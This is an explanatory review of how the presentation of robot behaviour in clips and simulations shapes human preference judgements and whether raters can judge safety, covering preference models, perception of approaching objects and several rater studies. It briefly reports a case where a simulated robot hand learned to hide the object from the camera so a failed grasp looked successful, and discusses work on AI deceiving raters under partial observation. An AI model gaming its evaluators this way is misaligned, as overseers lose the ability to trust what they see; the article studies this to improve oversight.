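# How the presentation of robot behaviour changes what people prefer, and whether raters can judge safety from video or simulation

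## What are people asked when they compare robot behaviours?

In a preference comparison, a person sees two examples of robot behaviour and says which is better. Researchers in robotics and automated driving use the answers to compare robots, or to train them towards behaviour that people like. The examples are usually video clips or computer simulations. This makes the answers cheap to collect, but some properties that matter for safety, such as how hard a vehicle brakes or how fast a gap closes, are hard to see in a clip. The camera angle, the caption and the wording of the question can also affect the answer.

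Suppose a delivery robot has to pass a person standing in a corridor. In clip A it drives almost straight, passes 40 centimetres from the person and reaches the end of the corridor in 8 seconds. In clip B it swings wide and takes 12 seconds. Each clip shows a trajectory, which is the robot's path and its speed at each moment. A rater watches both clips and clicks one of two buttons to answer the question "Which do you prefer?" The rater may be a volunteer in a laboratory or a worker paid to label clips online.

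In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) asked 31 people to compare pairs of trajectories of a small wheeled robot crossing a simulated room with boxes on the floor and one person standing in it. Both trajectories in a pair had the same start and goal, but the display marked neither. Raters watched one trajectory, then the other, and could choose only after both had finished. They could not replay a pair or call it a tie.

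*PAWS* (2026), a study of robot arms, shows raters two videos side by side, each with play, pause and stop buttons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used clips of one to two seconds and let raters answer that the two were equally good or that they could not compare them. A rater who can pause a video can check a gap that passes quickly in a one-second clip.

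### Ranking robots and training them

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways to check robot behaviour, explains that both uses of the answers start from the same question. One use, ranking, does not change the robots. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranked six control programs for simulated robot arms using 8,749 comparisons by online workers, who did not know which programs they were watching. Both videos in a pair began from the same scene and instruction, and the workers had to write a reason for each choice.

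To train a robot, researchers use the answers to build a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and the robot learns to maximise its score. Christiano and colleagues did this in a loop: the robot acts, a person compares pairs of clips, a neural network adjusts its scores to fit the answers so far, and the robot practises whatever now scores highest. With 700 answers per task, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the scores built into the tasks. De Heuvel and colleagues used their navigation data similarly, but mixed the learned reward function with a hand-written one, at weights of 20% and 80% respectively.

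An oversight by the raters does more harm when a robot is being trained than when robots are being ranked, because the robot goes on to practise the behaviour they overlooked. In a ranking, the oversight puts a robot in the wrong place.

### From choices to scores

A choice between A and B is not yet a score. To get from one to the other, researchers use a preference model, an assumed formula for how a rater's values turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which recent work on robot arms such as *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) still uses. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

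P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two trajectories with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and the higher-scoring one's chance rises towards 100% as the gap between the scores grows. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. A trajectory's score is normally the sum of the rewards along it (the "partial return"), though some researchers prefer to add up how far each decision fell short of the best one available (the "regret").

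In an invented example for the corridor, the rater takes off half a point for each second of travel and 3 points if the robot comes within half a metre of the person. Clip A loses 4 points for time and 3 for the close pass, so it scores −7. Clip B loses only 6 points for time, so it scores −6. The difference, A minus B, is −1, and 1 / (1 + e^1) is about 0.27, so the rater should pick the close pass about 27% of the time and the wide one about 73%.

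Training reverses this calculation, inferring scores from percentages. Under the formula, for example, a choice rate of 27% can only come from a score difference of about −1. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) restate a proof that if raters follow the formula and see everything the score depends on, enough comparisons determine the total score of every trajectory, up to a constant added to all of them. They argue that in practice raters often don't see everything the score depends on.

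If the camera is behind the robot instead, the gap between robot and person hardly shows. The rater still dislikes close passes but does not notice this one. The rater therefore scores clip A at −4 and clip B still at −6, and the formula gives an 88% chance that the rater prefers A. A program that treated the 88% as an accurate measure of the rater's preferences would assign no penalty to passing close to people.

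In 2017, Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints, from the standard scores for their simulated robots, because a person watching a clip cannot see torque directly. That is reasonable in a simulation, where a large torque hurts nobody, but it would be a poor decision to ignore a delivery robot's stopping distance because raters could not see it.

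The same researchers allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which would move the 27% above to 29%. Random errors favour A and B equally, so they average out as more answers are collected. But a camera angle that hides the gap pushes every rater towards A, and asking more people to judge from the same angle does not correct this.

### How a presentation can change the answer

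In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out that training language models on human preferences relies on the strong assumption that the interface either does not matter or is already good enough to bring out people's stable preferences. Their experiments with a simple grid-based driving game suggest that this assumption is also unsafe when people compare trajectories. The presentation can change what raters notice, how much weight they give it, and what they take the question to mean.

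The clearest case of presentation changing what raters notice comes from a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes how the robot learned to block the camera's view of the object with its hand, which looked like a successful grasp on video. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help raters judge depth, and report that this fixed the problem. The fix did not require changing the question or the raters' values.

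Instructions can also suggest how much weight to give a property that raters can already see. In *CRED* (2026), raters compared routes for a robot that could cut across grass. The researchers told them that routes over grass may be less energy efficient, which gave them a reason to count the grass in the pictures against a route. This was deliberate, so that all raters would answer from the same known values and the researchers could check what the robot had learned.

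People can interpret a plainly worded question in a way the researchers didn't intend. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), 44 people sorted crates in a virtual workshop while a humanoid robot carried the crates to and fro. A pop-up asked, "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" When the system chose the moment to ask, 93% of the answers were positive on average. The researchers suspect that the wording contributed, because the robot made a safety stop whenever it came within a metre of somebody, so the distance was always literally "sufficient", even when it felt too small. They also suspect the timing, because the question appeared just as the robot finished a delivery. They tried only one wording, so its effect remains a plausible guess.

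With the invented numbers from the corridor, the possibilities look like this:

| What the rater does | Score of A (close pass) | Score of B (wide pass) | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the close pass and takes off 3 points | −7 | −6 | 27% |
| Does not notice the close pass | −4 | −6 | 88% |
| Sees the close pass and takes off 6 points | −10 | −6 | 2% |
| Thinks the question is about delivery time | −4 | −6 | 88% |

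Two of the rows end at 88%, one because raters missed the close pass and the other because they thought the question was about delivery time. A researcher cannot tell from the choices alone which of these happened, and so cannot tell whether raters need a better view or a better question.

For a similar reason, it is hard to distinguish how much a rater notices a property from how much weight they give it. The Bradley–Terry model normally has no term for attention, but Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) add one in *Asking Smarter Questions*. They multiply each property's contribution to the score by a number for how much the rater attends to it, and zero removes the property. But half the attention at a weight of 3 gives the same choices as full attention at a weight of 1.5. Merker and colleagues therefore fix the attention numbers in advance. The robot asks the rater to focus on the property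 it is unsure about, and they assume that the rater does. But this request can also make a rater question how much the property should matter. One of their 12 participants, who was judging a robot arm with a cup of coffee, was unsure "how much to prioritize" the named property over the others.

### Measured safety and perceived safety

The question "Which do you prefer?" does not mention safety, and a question that did could mean either measured or perceived safety. A computer calculates measured safety from recorded positions, speeds and contacts, for instance from the time to collision (the seconds until two bodies would touch if both kept their present velocity). Perceived safety is how safe the behaviour seems to the person judging it. In their workshop, Coroiu and colleagues calculated the threat from time to collision and asked about the feeling of safety in a questionnaire.

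In *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025) built a 12-item questionnaire to measure perceived danger, which they define as the expectation of harm from a real or imagined encounter. It covers feelings such as nervousness, the chance of injury, how menacing the robot is, and how alert the person has to be. They warn that perceived and actual danger "do not perfectly align". They cite a rise in crash rates among new drivers who had taken skid training, possibly because the training made them feel safer than they were.

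Their experiment with a real robot is weaker evidence on this point, but it shows that whether perceived and measured safety agree depends partly on how safety is measured. A four-legged robot walked towards 21 people, one at a time, and dropped a screwdriver about a metre in front of them. It walked once at 0.5 metres per second and once at 2. It was never on a collision course, and the participants knew about its safeguards. They still rated the fast walk as more dangerous, at 2.37 against 2.09 on a six-point scale. If safety means the absence of contact, the two walks were equally safe and the participants were wrong to rate them differently. But a robot moving four times as fast leaves a quarter of the time to react if a safeguard fails, so they may have been responding to a real difference in risk.

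For someone training a robot on preference comparisons, a trajectory that looks calm but leaves too little room to stop is more worrying than one that looks alarming but is harmless, because raters will at least complain about the alarming one.

### Why researchers use clips and simulations

Cost is one reason researchers often don't put raters next to the actual robot, despite the case for doing so. Wan and colleagues describe human judgements as the label closest to a task's real purpose, but expensive to collect. Using clips reduces that expense considerably. In the 2017 experiments, raters averaged three to five seconds per question, and a whole experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. With a physical robot, somebody has to supervise every trial and reset the scene afterwards.

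Recordings are also repeatable. De Heuvel and colleagues could show each person the same 25 pairs in virtual reality, both from above and from the viewpoint of the person standing in the room. No robot could have re-enacted them exactly. Jangir and colleagues also give repeatability as a reason for moving their comparisons into simulation, and add that real tests are unsafe at scale. They checked whether simulated rankings carry over to real robots on a single task, putting a carrot on a plate, with three of their six programs. The same two succeeded and the same one failed in both settings, which is encouraging but very limited evidence.

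The risk to participants also depends on how the behaviour is presented. *PAWS* describes its labelling as free of risk because people only watched videos. Molan and colleagues used a real robot, so they needed obstacle avoidance, a limit on how far it could walk, a timer and an emergency stop. These precautions kept the danger ratings at the low end of the scale. Merker and colleagues point out that it is unsafe to let a robot arm carry out arbitrary trajectories near a person, but that with a safety filter the person sees only acceptable behaviour. A reward function fitted to such data tends to score bad behaviour too highly.

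Simulation removes the physical danger, but researchers may still filter what they show raters. De Heuvel and colleagues left out every trajectory that ended in a collision, to keep the pairs meaningful. Their raters therefore never compared a crash with a safe pass, and the explicit penalty for collisions came from the hand-written part of the reward function.

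## Which properties of robot motion are hard to see?

After researchers remove the crashes from a set of clips, the remaining trajectories differ in safety mostly because of speed, distance and timing. Researchers describe these differences with summary statistics, each a single number for a whole trajectory. Raters have to judge them by eye, which is easy for some properties and nearly impossible for others.

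### The usual summary statistics

Mean speed is the length of the path divided by the time taken, and peak speed is the highest speed at any moment. Stops are measured by their number and total duration, and both depend on the speed at or below which the robot counts as stopped. If that cut-off is zero, a robot creeping forward at 0.05 metres per second doesn't count as stopped, though for most practical purposes it has. Closest distance is the smallest gap between the robot and the person. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and it unbalances a standing passenger when a bus driver suddenly brakes. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a robot 3 metres from a standing person and approaching at 1.5 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds.

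*SocNavBench* (Biswas, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is a simulator that calculates most of these statistics while replaying the recorded paths of real pedestrians, with an average of 44 pedestrians in each of 33 scenes. At each moment it calculates the robot's time to collision with every pedestrian, extending both paths in a straight line, and keeps the smallest value. It caps times at 10 seconds and distances at 10 metres. Biswas and colleagues chose these caps because pedestrians beyond them hardly affect the robot, and because a few very large values would raise the average and make the robot look safer than it is.

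The straight-line assumption can make a robot look more dangerous or safer than it is. A robot heading towards a person gets a short time to collision even if it is about to turn. A robot following half a metre behind a person at the same speed gets the full 10 seconds, because the gap isn't closing. Biswas and colleagues treat following a crowd closely as a mild case, since it disturbs nobody's path. But if the person in front stops dead, a robot moving at 1.3 metres per second covers that half metre in about 0.4 seconds. They do recommend reading time to collision and closest distance together.

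### What averages hide

The caps limit the influence of harmless moments, but an average can still hide a dangerous one. Suppose a robot takes 20 seconds to cross a room. Its time to collision is at the 10-second cap for 19 of those seconds and half a second for the remaining one. The average is about 9.5 seconds.

Mean speed can mislead too. Suppose two robots approach a standing person from 5 metres away. Robot A drives at 1.0 metre per second until the gap is 2 metres, then slows continuously to keep its time to collision at 2 seconds, so its speed is 0.75 metres per second at 1.5 metres and 0.5 at 1 metre. Robot B drives at a constant 0.6 metres per second. Both turn away when the gap is 0.9 metres.

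A takes 3 seconds to cover the first 3 metres and 2 × ln(2/0.9), or about 1.6 seconds, to cover the remaining 1.1 metres. B takes 6.8 seconds for the same approach.

| Up to the turn | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed | 0.89 m/s | 0.60 m/s |
| Peak speed | 1.0 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| Stops | 0 | 0 |
| Closest distance | 0.9 m | 0.9 m |
| Average time to collision | 3.0 s | 4.9 s |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.0 s | 1.5 s |
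| Speed when the turn begins | 0.45 m/s | 0.60 m/s |

If the steering failed 0.9 metres from the person and the speed stayed the same, B would hit the person after 1.5 seconds at 0.6 metres per second, while A would take 2 seconds and hit at 0.45 metres per second. Yet B looks safer on speed and even on average time to collision. B's time to collision is below 2 seconds only during the half second it takes to cover the last 30 centimetres before the turn, and a rater would have to notice this at the end of a seven-second approach.

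Biswas and colleagues compared four navigation programs in simulation. Social Forces, which steers as if pedestrians were pushing the robot away, was the fastest, averaging 1.09 metres per second out of a possible 1.2. It also had the longest times to collision and got through 32 of the 33 scenes without hitting anybody. ORCA was the slowest, averaging 0.80 metres per second, and hit pedestrians 15 times. It tended to react late and then back away from people, which slowed it down without always preventing the collision. The replayed pedestrians never step aside, so a real crowd would probably have avoided some of these collisions, but mean speed would still have been a poor guide to which program was safer.

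Average jerk is even harder to interpret. For Social Forces the mean was 2.7 metres per second cubed and the standard deviation was 28, as you would expect from a smooth trip with a few violent moments. *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) averages the square of the jerk instead, so that one hard jolt counts for more than several gentle ones. It also measures the share of the trip that the robot spends within 1.2 metres of a person, and the share it spends above 1.5 metres per second, the top of the normal walking range. The distance measure catches a long intrusion that closest distance would miss, but it treats a gap of 1.1 metres and a gap of 10 centimetres as the same.

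### How people see something approaching

A person in the robot's way has no tape measure. What they have is an image of the robot that grows as it comes closer, which psychologists call looming. In 1976 the psychologist David Lee, in *A Theory of Visual Control of Braking Based on Information about Time-to-Collision*, worked out that this growth is enough to give the time to collision. For a robot of width w at distance d, closing at speed v, and not yet filling much of the view:

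image size ≈ w / d

growth rate ≈ w × v / d²

image size / growth rate ≈ d / v = time to collision

The width cancels out, so the person doesn't need to know how big the robot is, how far away it is or how fast it is moving. Lee argued that this is the simplest visual information sufficient to control braking, and that drivers could probably pick it up easily.

It is less clear whether drivers use the ratio to decide when to brake. *Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following* (2026) summarises simulator experiments in which drivers braked once enough evidence had built up, rather than at a fixed time to collision or a fixed growth rate. Other work it reviews suggests that drivers rely mainly on looming in emergencies and on relative speed in routine following.

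The ratio is also useless if the growth is too slow to see. In *Scaling of Relative Velocity Between Vehicles*, Hoffmann and Mortimer (1996) asked four groups of people to rate the relative speed between their own car and the car ahead. People could do this only when the angle covered by the car ahead changed by more than about 0.003 radians (0.17 degrees) per second. Engineering students came closer to the real values than members of the public, because they found it easier to think in ratios. So some of the difference between people comes from the rating task, and the threshold doesn't depend only on the eye.

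Researchers who reconstruct accidents have suggested a threshold about ten times higher. *The Psychological and Accident Reconstruction “Thresholds” of Drivers' Detection of Relative Velocity* (Mortimer, Hoffmann and Kiefer, 2014) discusses the discrepancy and recommends the lower figure as the true limit of perception. That seems right for people trying to judge relative speed, but raters deciding which of two robots looks nicer may have a much higher threshold.

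Markkula, Uludağ and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses*, found that no single threshold of growth rate explains when people notice that the image of a car ahead is growing. They analysed the responses of 22 people who watched a picture of the back of a car on a screen and pressed a key as soon as they saw it start to grow, as if the car were braking. People responded at lower growth rates when the picture grew slowly than when it grew quickly. Markkula and colleagues explain this with a model in which the brain adds up the growth over time, so a weak signal over a long period can have the same effect as a strong signal over a short one. They warn that assuming a fixed threshold can make the estimated moment of detection wrong by several seconds.

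The figure of 0.003 is therefore a rule of thumb, and clip length matters as well as growth rate. Average response times in the experiment ranged from 1.1 to 2.4 seconds for people who were already looking at the right spot and knew what to look for. The clips that Christiano and colleagues showed their raters lasted only one to two seconds.

Robot A's advantage over B comes from slowing down during the approach, which may be particularly hard to see. In *Three-Dimensional Motion Perception*, Lee, Ales and Harris (2020) tested whether people can detect a change of speed in a looming object. They kept the total distance and duration the same so that observers could not use either as a cue. The results were consistent with observers not responding specifically to the change of speed.

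### Small screens and views from above

A robot half a metre wide that is 8 metres from a person and moving straight towards them at 1 metre per second spans 0.5/8, or about 0.063 radians, of their view. Its image grows at 0.5 × 1/8², or about 0.008 radians per second, which is well above 0.003 radians per second.

Showing the same scene on a display can shrink all its angles threefold. This is about what happens when two clips play side by side on a 24-inch monitor, if the camera's field of view was 70 degrees and the rater sits 60 centimetres from the screen. The robot now covers 0.021 radians and grows at 0.0026 radians per second, just under the threshold. The ratio of size to growth rate is still 8 seconds, so a rater who could see the growth could still get the time to collision from the screen.

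Eclipse's *Tau Theory*, which documents a simulated driver, gives a formula for the longest time to collision that a person can perceive:

longest perceptible time to collision = √(w / (v × threshold))

In person, a viewer can see this robot approaching about 13 seconds before contact. The small display in effect triples the threshold, which cuts the time to 7.5 seconds. Hardly anybody needs to react to a slow delivery robot that early, so the loss is tolerable. For a car 1.8 metres wide, closing at 15 metres per second, the time falls from 6.3 seconds in person to 3.7 on the display, and a driver might well want to brake during the seconds lost. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) includes a looming threshold in its driver model to account for this limit on perception. Beyond a certain distance, the modelled driver cannot perceive changes in the other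 vehicle's speed, and so recognises late that a car ahead has braked.

In a top-down view, the robot stays the same size as it moves across the map towards the person. A rater can still estimate the time to collision, because dividing the gap on the screen by the speed at which it shrinks gives the right answer at any scale, but this takes deliberate attention to two moving shapes. *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance* describes looming, the growth of an approaching object in the visual field, as apparently the primary alerting signal for human drivers and other animals. It notes that a person may raise a hand against an approaching object a second or so before realising what it is. A symbol on a map presumably causes no such reaction. A camera at the side of the corridor causes a milder version of the same problem, because the robot is approaching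 the person in the scene rather than the rater.

A top-down view shows the gap clearly, so it is better for judging closest distance, though it is worse for sensing an approach. Experiments that vary the viewpoint are needed to find out which of these matters more to people's choices.

### Judging speed and smoothness from video

Perceived speed depends heavily on the camera, even though speed seems like the easiest property to judge from a clip. In *Increasing the Perceived Camera Velocity in 3D Racing Games* (2017), Holm, Skovhus and Kraus asked 40 people to match the speed of a rolling ball under one camera setting to its speed under another. The camera followed the ball from behind. The reference view was 60 degrees wide, from 20 degrees above the ground.

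| Camera setting | Speed that people chose as a match | How the motion looked |
|---|---|---|
| View 90 degrees wide | 32–35% too low | Faster |
| View 120 degrees wide | 54–60% too low | Much faster |
| Camera 60 degrees above the ground | 13–36% too low | Faster |
| Strong motion blur | 20–42% too high | Slower |

The target speeds were 30 and 70 metres per second, which suit a racing game but are far above a delivery robot's speed. Camera height had a much larger effect at 70 than at 30, so its effect might be negligible at 1 metre per second. Still, if two robots are filmed with different lenses, a rater's comparison will partly reflect the difference in lenses.

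Background detail also affects how fast motion looks. When Peng, Groth and colleagues removed fine detail such as zebra crossings and street clutter from a virtual-reality driving scene, the same speed looked slower to the people moving through it. Simulators often have bare floors and plain walls, so a simulated ride may look slower than the same ride along a real street.

Frame rate seems to matter less for perceived speed, and experiments that varied it directly have found no significant effect. But a low frame rate captures a brief event in fewer frames. At 10 frames per second, the half second in which robot B is less than 2 seconds from a collision takes up five frames.

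Even with a fixed camera, people have only a rough sense of whether a clip is playing at its true speed. In *Speed Biases With Real-Life Video Clips*, Rossi, Montanaro and de'Sperati (2018) let people adjust the playback speed of everyday scenes until it looked natural. They usually set it too high, which means the true speed had looked too slow. The average error ranged from 2% for a walk through a crowded street to 32% for purely physical motion such as waves on a shore. Shrinking the picture from 21 inches to about 5 made no difference. This doesn't contradict the arithmetic about small displays, because people were judging whether a familiar scene moved at its usual pace, not how soon something would reach them. A rater who has never seen a particular robot doesn't know its usual pace.

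Speeding up a clip to save raters' time adds another error. In *Time and video speed perception*, people's estimates of altered playback speeds were biased towards normal speed, so they underestimated how much time-lapse clips had been sped up. If a clip plays at four times real speed and a rater thinks it plays at double speed, the rater will think the robot is twice as fast as it is.

The evidence on acceleration and jerk is mixed. Schulz, Holthaus and colleagues (2020), in *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving*, had people tidy a home together with a robot that changed speed either linearly or with the gradual starts and stops that animators use. Average questionnaire scores did not differ significantly. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026), which concerns manufacturing, the speed profile of a robot during an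 avoidance movement changed how people rated it on scales such as confident–hesitant and smooth–rough, but did not affect their reported workload. People evidently noticed something about the change of speed, but "hesitant" describes an impression of the robot's character, so it would be risky to read it as an estimate of how hard the robot braked.

### When people meet the robot in person

Pedestrians who meet a robot in person seem to respond to time to collision. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had 32 people walk towards a wheeled robot in a corridor and rate their comfort. Of the six properties they recorded, the shortest time to collision correlated most strongly with comfort, followed by closest distance and speed. The correlations were only moderate, and the properties are related to each other, since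 a faster robot also tends to have a shorter time to collision.

Their measure, "projected" time to collision, is the distance between robot and person divided by the rate at which that distance is shrinking, even if the two are not on course to touch. Its figures are not comparable with those from *SocNavBench*. For example, if a narrow robot drives past a standing person at 1 metre per second, on a path 1 metre to the side, its projected time to collision falls to 2 seconds, but its time to collision in *SocNavBench* would stay at the 10-second cap.

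*Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, 2026) used the projected measure to compare four navigation programs on a real robot. Ten young men each walked towards the robot 20 times, five times per program, from about 30 metres away. All four programs were social force models, in which an imaginary force pushes the robot away from people. The push grew as the person got nearer in the distance version, and as the projected time to collision fell in the time version. The other two programs were predictive variants of these, which averaged the push over the next two seconds, assuming that the robot and the person would keep their current velocities.

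The time version acts very suddenly. With the researchers' settings, and leaving out the walls, the push and the speed that the robot aims for are:

push = e^((2.5 − time to collision) / 0.2)

target speed = 2 × e^(−push / 140)

When a collision is 2 seconds away, the push is about 12 and the robot's target speed is 1.8 metres per second. At 1.5 seconds, the push is about 148 and the target speed falls to 0.7 metres per second. At 1.2 seconds, the target speed is nearly zero, so the robot almost stops in front of the person.

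Jafari and colleagues examined the videos and judged the predictive variants "quite visually similar" to the originals. They could not make out the small differences in individual trials, only across many of them. The time and distance versions were easy to tell apart, because the time version slowed down earlier and nearly stopped. The recorded measures differed as follows:

| Measure | Time version compared with distance version | Effect of adding prediction |
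|---|---|---|
| Shortest projected time to collision | Clearly longer | Marginal gain |
| Average speed within 5 m of the person | Lower | Higher in the distance version, lower in the time version |
| Sharpest curve in the path | Sharper | Gentler in the distance version, little change in the time version |

The participants' ratings of comfort, smoothness, distance and speed did not differ significantly between the predictive variants and the originals. But the experiment had only ten participants, all young men from a mechanical engineering department who already trusted robots, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. The researchers also judged visual similarity themselves instead of testing it with raters. Prediction hardly changed the shortest time to collision, so there was little difference in safety to see. The study is therefore weak evidence that people overlook large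 differences in safety, though it does suggest that small ones can go unnoticed in a single clip.

The near-stops are more troubling because people did see them. Some participants took them for hesitation and reported more discomfort, even though the time version left more time before a potential collision. This discomfort wasn't general, since the time version without prediction had a median comfort rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for each of the other programs.

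## Can raters judge safety from a clip?

To check whether raters judge safety correctly, researchers need a standard to compare the ratings with. Some set the level of danger in advance, for example by choosing how closely a car follows and how hard the car ahead brakes. Others apply a rule, such as whether the car left its lane. Others stop the clip just before something goes wrong and ask raters what they expect to happen. These checks vary a lot in how difficult they are for raters. Almost anyone can tell whether a car hits somebody, but it is much harder to tell whether it had one second to spare or two.

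### Danger that researchers scripted

In the largest study, *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 2,164 licensed drivers simulated motorway scenes involving an automated car. The 105 scenes were of four types: the car ahead brakes hard, a car merges in front and then brakes, a car changes lanes towards the automated car, or the automated car itself merges into dense traffic. In all but the lane-change scenes, the researchers combined three gaps (5, 15 and 25 metres), three speeds (80, 100 and 120 kilometres per hour) and three strengths of braking (2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared).

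Each scene was cut into six-second clips. After each clip, participants rated its most dangerous moment from 0 to 10. Each person rated 16 scenes, or 84 clips.

The ratings followed everything the researchers varied. With more than 140,000 ratings, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant, so the size of the effects is more informative. This is η², a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1:

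| Type of scene | Gap | Speed | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 0.321 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| Car merges in front, then brakes | 0.169 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Automated car merges | 0.136 | 0.018 | 0.005 |

Going by the physics, braking should matter more than this. Suppose that two cars travel at the same speed, the one in front brakes and the one behind doesn't react. The gap closes after

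time = √(2 × gap / braking)

| | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 25 m | 5.0 s | 2.5 s |
| Gap of 5 m | 2.2 s | 1.1 s |

Shrinking the gap from 25 to 5 metres cuts the time by a factor of 2.2, and the harder braking by a factor of 2. The two changes are about equally dangerous by this measure, but raters responded strongly to the gap and hardly at all to the braking.

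The comparison is somewhat unfair to the raters. They could see the gap throughout a scene, while the car ahead braked in only part of it, and the η² values pool all the clips. The calculation also leaves out the automated car's own response. Still, the pattern fits the evidence that people have trouble seeing when an approaching object changes speed.

It is also reasonable to worry about a small gap, even though close following at a steady speed does not shorten the time to collision. In estimates by He and colleagues, perceived risk peaked at 5.4 in one clip of steady close following, slightly above the 5.1 for a clip from a different scene, where the car ahead braked.

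There is some evidence that raters respond to braking while it happens. He et al. converted the ratings into a continuous curve of perceived risk, trained a neural network to predict the curve from the cars' motion, and calculated how much each property of the motion contributed to the predictions. At medium levels of risk, properties such as relative speed and the braking needed to avoid a crash made up 58% of the total contribution while risk was rising, and 43% while it was steady.

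This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers drew the curve by assuming that perceived risk rises at scripted moments such as the start of braking. Information about braking will therefore help a network predict the curve, whatever the raters were looking at.

### Removing the raters who disagreed

After excluding people who didn't finish or who finished faster than the clips could play, He and colleagues should have had 181,776 ratings, at 84 clips per person. They analysed 141,628, about 22% fewer, because they also checked each person's five or six ratings of each scene. They dropped those ratings if they correlated below 0.3 with the average ratings for the same clips.

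The check was meant to catch people who weren't paying attention, and it does catch most random clicking. With five ratings, roughly 70% of random sequences would fall below 0.3. But it also catches attentive people who missed the danger. Here is an invented scene in which the car ahead brakes in the third clip:

| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Clip 4 | Clip 5 | Correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
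| Group average | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | | |
| Rater who notices late | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0.21 | Dropped |
| Rater who is barely worried | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 | Kept |

A rater who notices the danger late gives sensible ratings, but one clip too late. A rater who is barely worried isn't excluded, because a correlation compares how the ratings rise and fall, not how high they are. If a rater saw no danger and answered 0 all five times, the correlation can't be calculated, and the published description of the check doesn't cover that case.

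The check therefore inflates agreement about when a scene becomes dangerous. Clip number had a very large effect on ratings (η² between 0.29 and 0.57), but this is partly circular, because the researchers had removed people whose ratings rose and fell at other times. The effect of the gap is less suspect, because they removed nobody for rating one scene as safer than another. Even so, removing noisy ratings makes any real effect look stronger.

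The dropped ratings are the most interesting for estimating how often people miss a hazard. Some came from people who weren't watching and others from people who watched but didn't see the hazard, and the total doesn't show how many there were of each. The same problem arises when researchers clean a preference dataset by discarding raters who disagree with the majority.

The study shows that the average rating from a few hundred drivers tracks large differences in following distance. He and colleagues say they did not calibrate perceived risk against objective risk, so the study can't show whether a clip rated 6 is more dangerous than one rated 5.

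### Leaving the lane

Software testers often use a cruder check to decide whether a simulated drive passes or fails, which is whether the self-driving car stays in its lane. Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, asked 50 people, most of them computer scientists, to watch such drives in two simulators and rate the safety of each from 1 to 5. Participants watched some drives on a monitor and others through a virtual-reality headset, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two.

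Raters tended to give lower scores to drives that failed, but the effect was modest. If you picked one rating of a failed drive and one of a passed drive at random, the passed drive would have the higher rating 66% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if ratings were unrelated to failure.

Some of the gap between 66% and 100% comes from the lane rule. Birchler and colleagues give the example of a car that drives through a red light but passes the test because it stays in its lane. Participants also complained about cars that took speed bumps or bends too fast, which the rule doesn't cover. One rater scored a drive with obstacles as "safe" although the car left the road at the end, since "there was no object it bumped into", which is a reasonable view of the risk but contradicts the rule.

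The researchers also added obstacles to some drives, with different effects depending on whether the car stayed in its lane:

| Drives | Chance that the one without obstacles gets the higher rating | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Car left its lane | 71% | below 0.001 |
| Car stayed in its lane | 56% | 0.06 |

The participants' comments suggest that they were recognising and marking down crashes, rather than making the subtler judgement that leaving the lane is worse when there is something to hit. In many of the drives with obstacles, the car hit something. One participant described it getting stuck against an obstacle and trying to drive through it.

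The drives in which the car stayed in its lane are closer to a test of fine judgement, since a car can pass an obstacle with plenty of room or almost none. One participant noticed that the car came "too close" to an obstacle. But the analysis didn't include how close the car came, so it is unclear whether the small difference in ratings was appropriate. The p-values are also too low, because each person gave many ratings and the test treated them as independent.

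Participants felt safer when they could control the car's speed from a keyboard, and would rate a drive with this control higher than one without it 60% of the time. The control may simply have reassured them, or they may have judged the risk correctly, since someone who can slow the car down can avoid some accidents. The car still steered itself, and it crashed in some of these drives.

### Collisions on a map

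Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of preference comparisons, and one of the smallest, in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*. They showed 21 people seven pairs of top-down driving clips side by side. After explaining the map symbols, they asked which trajectory in each pair was preferable. They compared the answers with a rule that prioritises avoiding collisions and pavements, then ending close to the target, then taking a short path.

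| What separated the two trajectories | Votes that matched the rule |
|---|---|
| One hits a car | 21 of 21 |
| One drives over a pavement | 21 of 21 |
| One hits a pedestrian | 20 of 21 |
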